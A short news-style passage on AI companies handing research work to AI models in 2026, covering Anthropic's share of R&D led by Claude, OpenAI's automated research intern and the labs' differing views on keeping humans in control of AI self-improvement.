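In September 2026, several AI companies described how much of their research they had handed over to AI, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervised it. This figure doesn't measure how often people reject or redo Claude's work, which would be a better guide to what their supervision adds.

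OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. At both companies, people still chose the goals and oversaw the work, while AI did more of the steps in between.

The companies differ over how far this should go. Elon Musk said in March that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" when his company, xAI, improves its Grok models. OpenAI said that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily an outcome to pursue, and that any decision to proceed must depend on being able to preserve human control.
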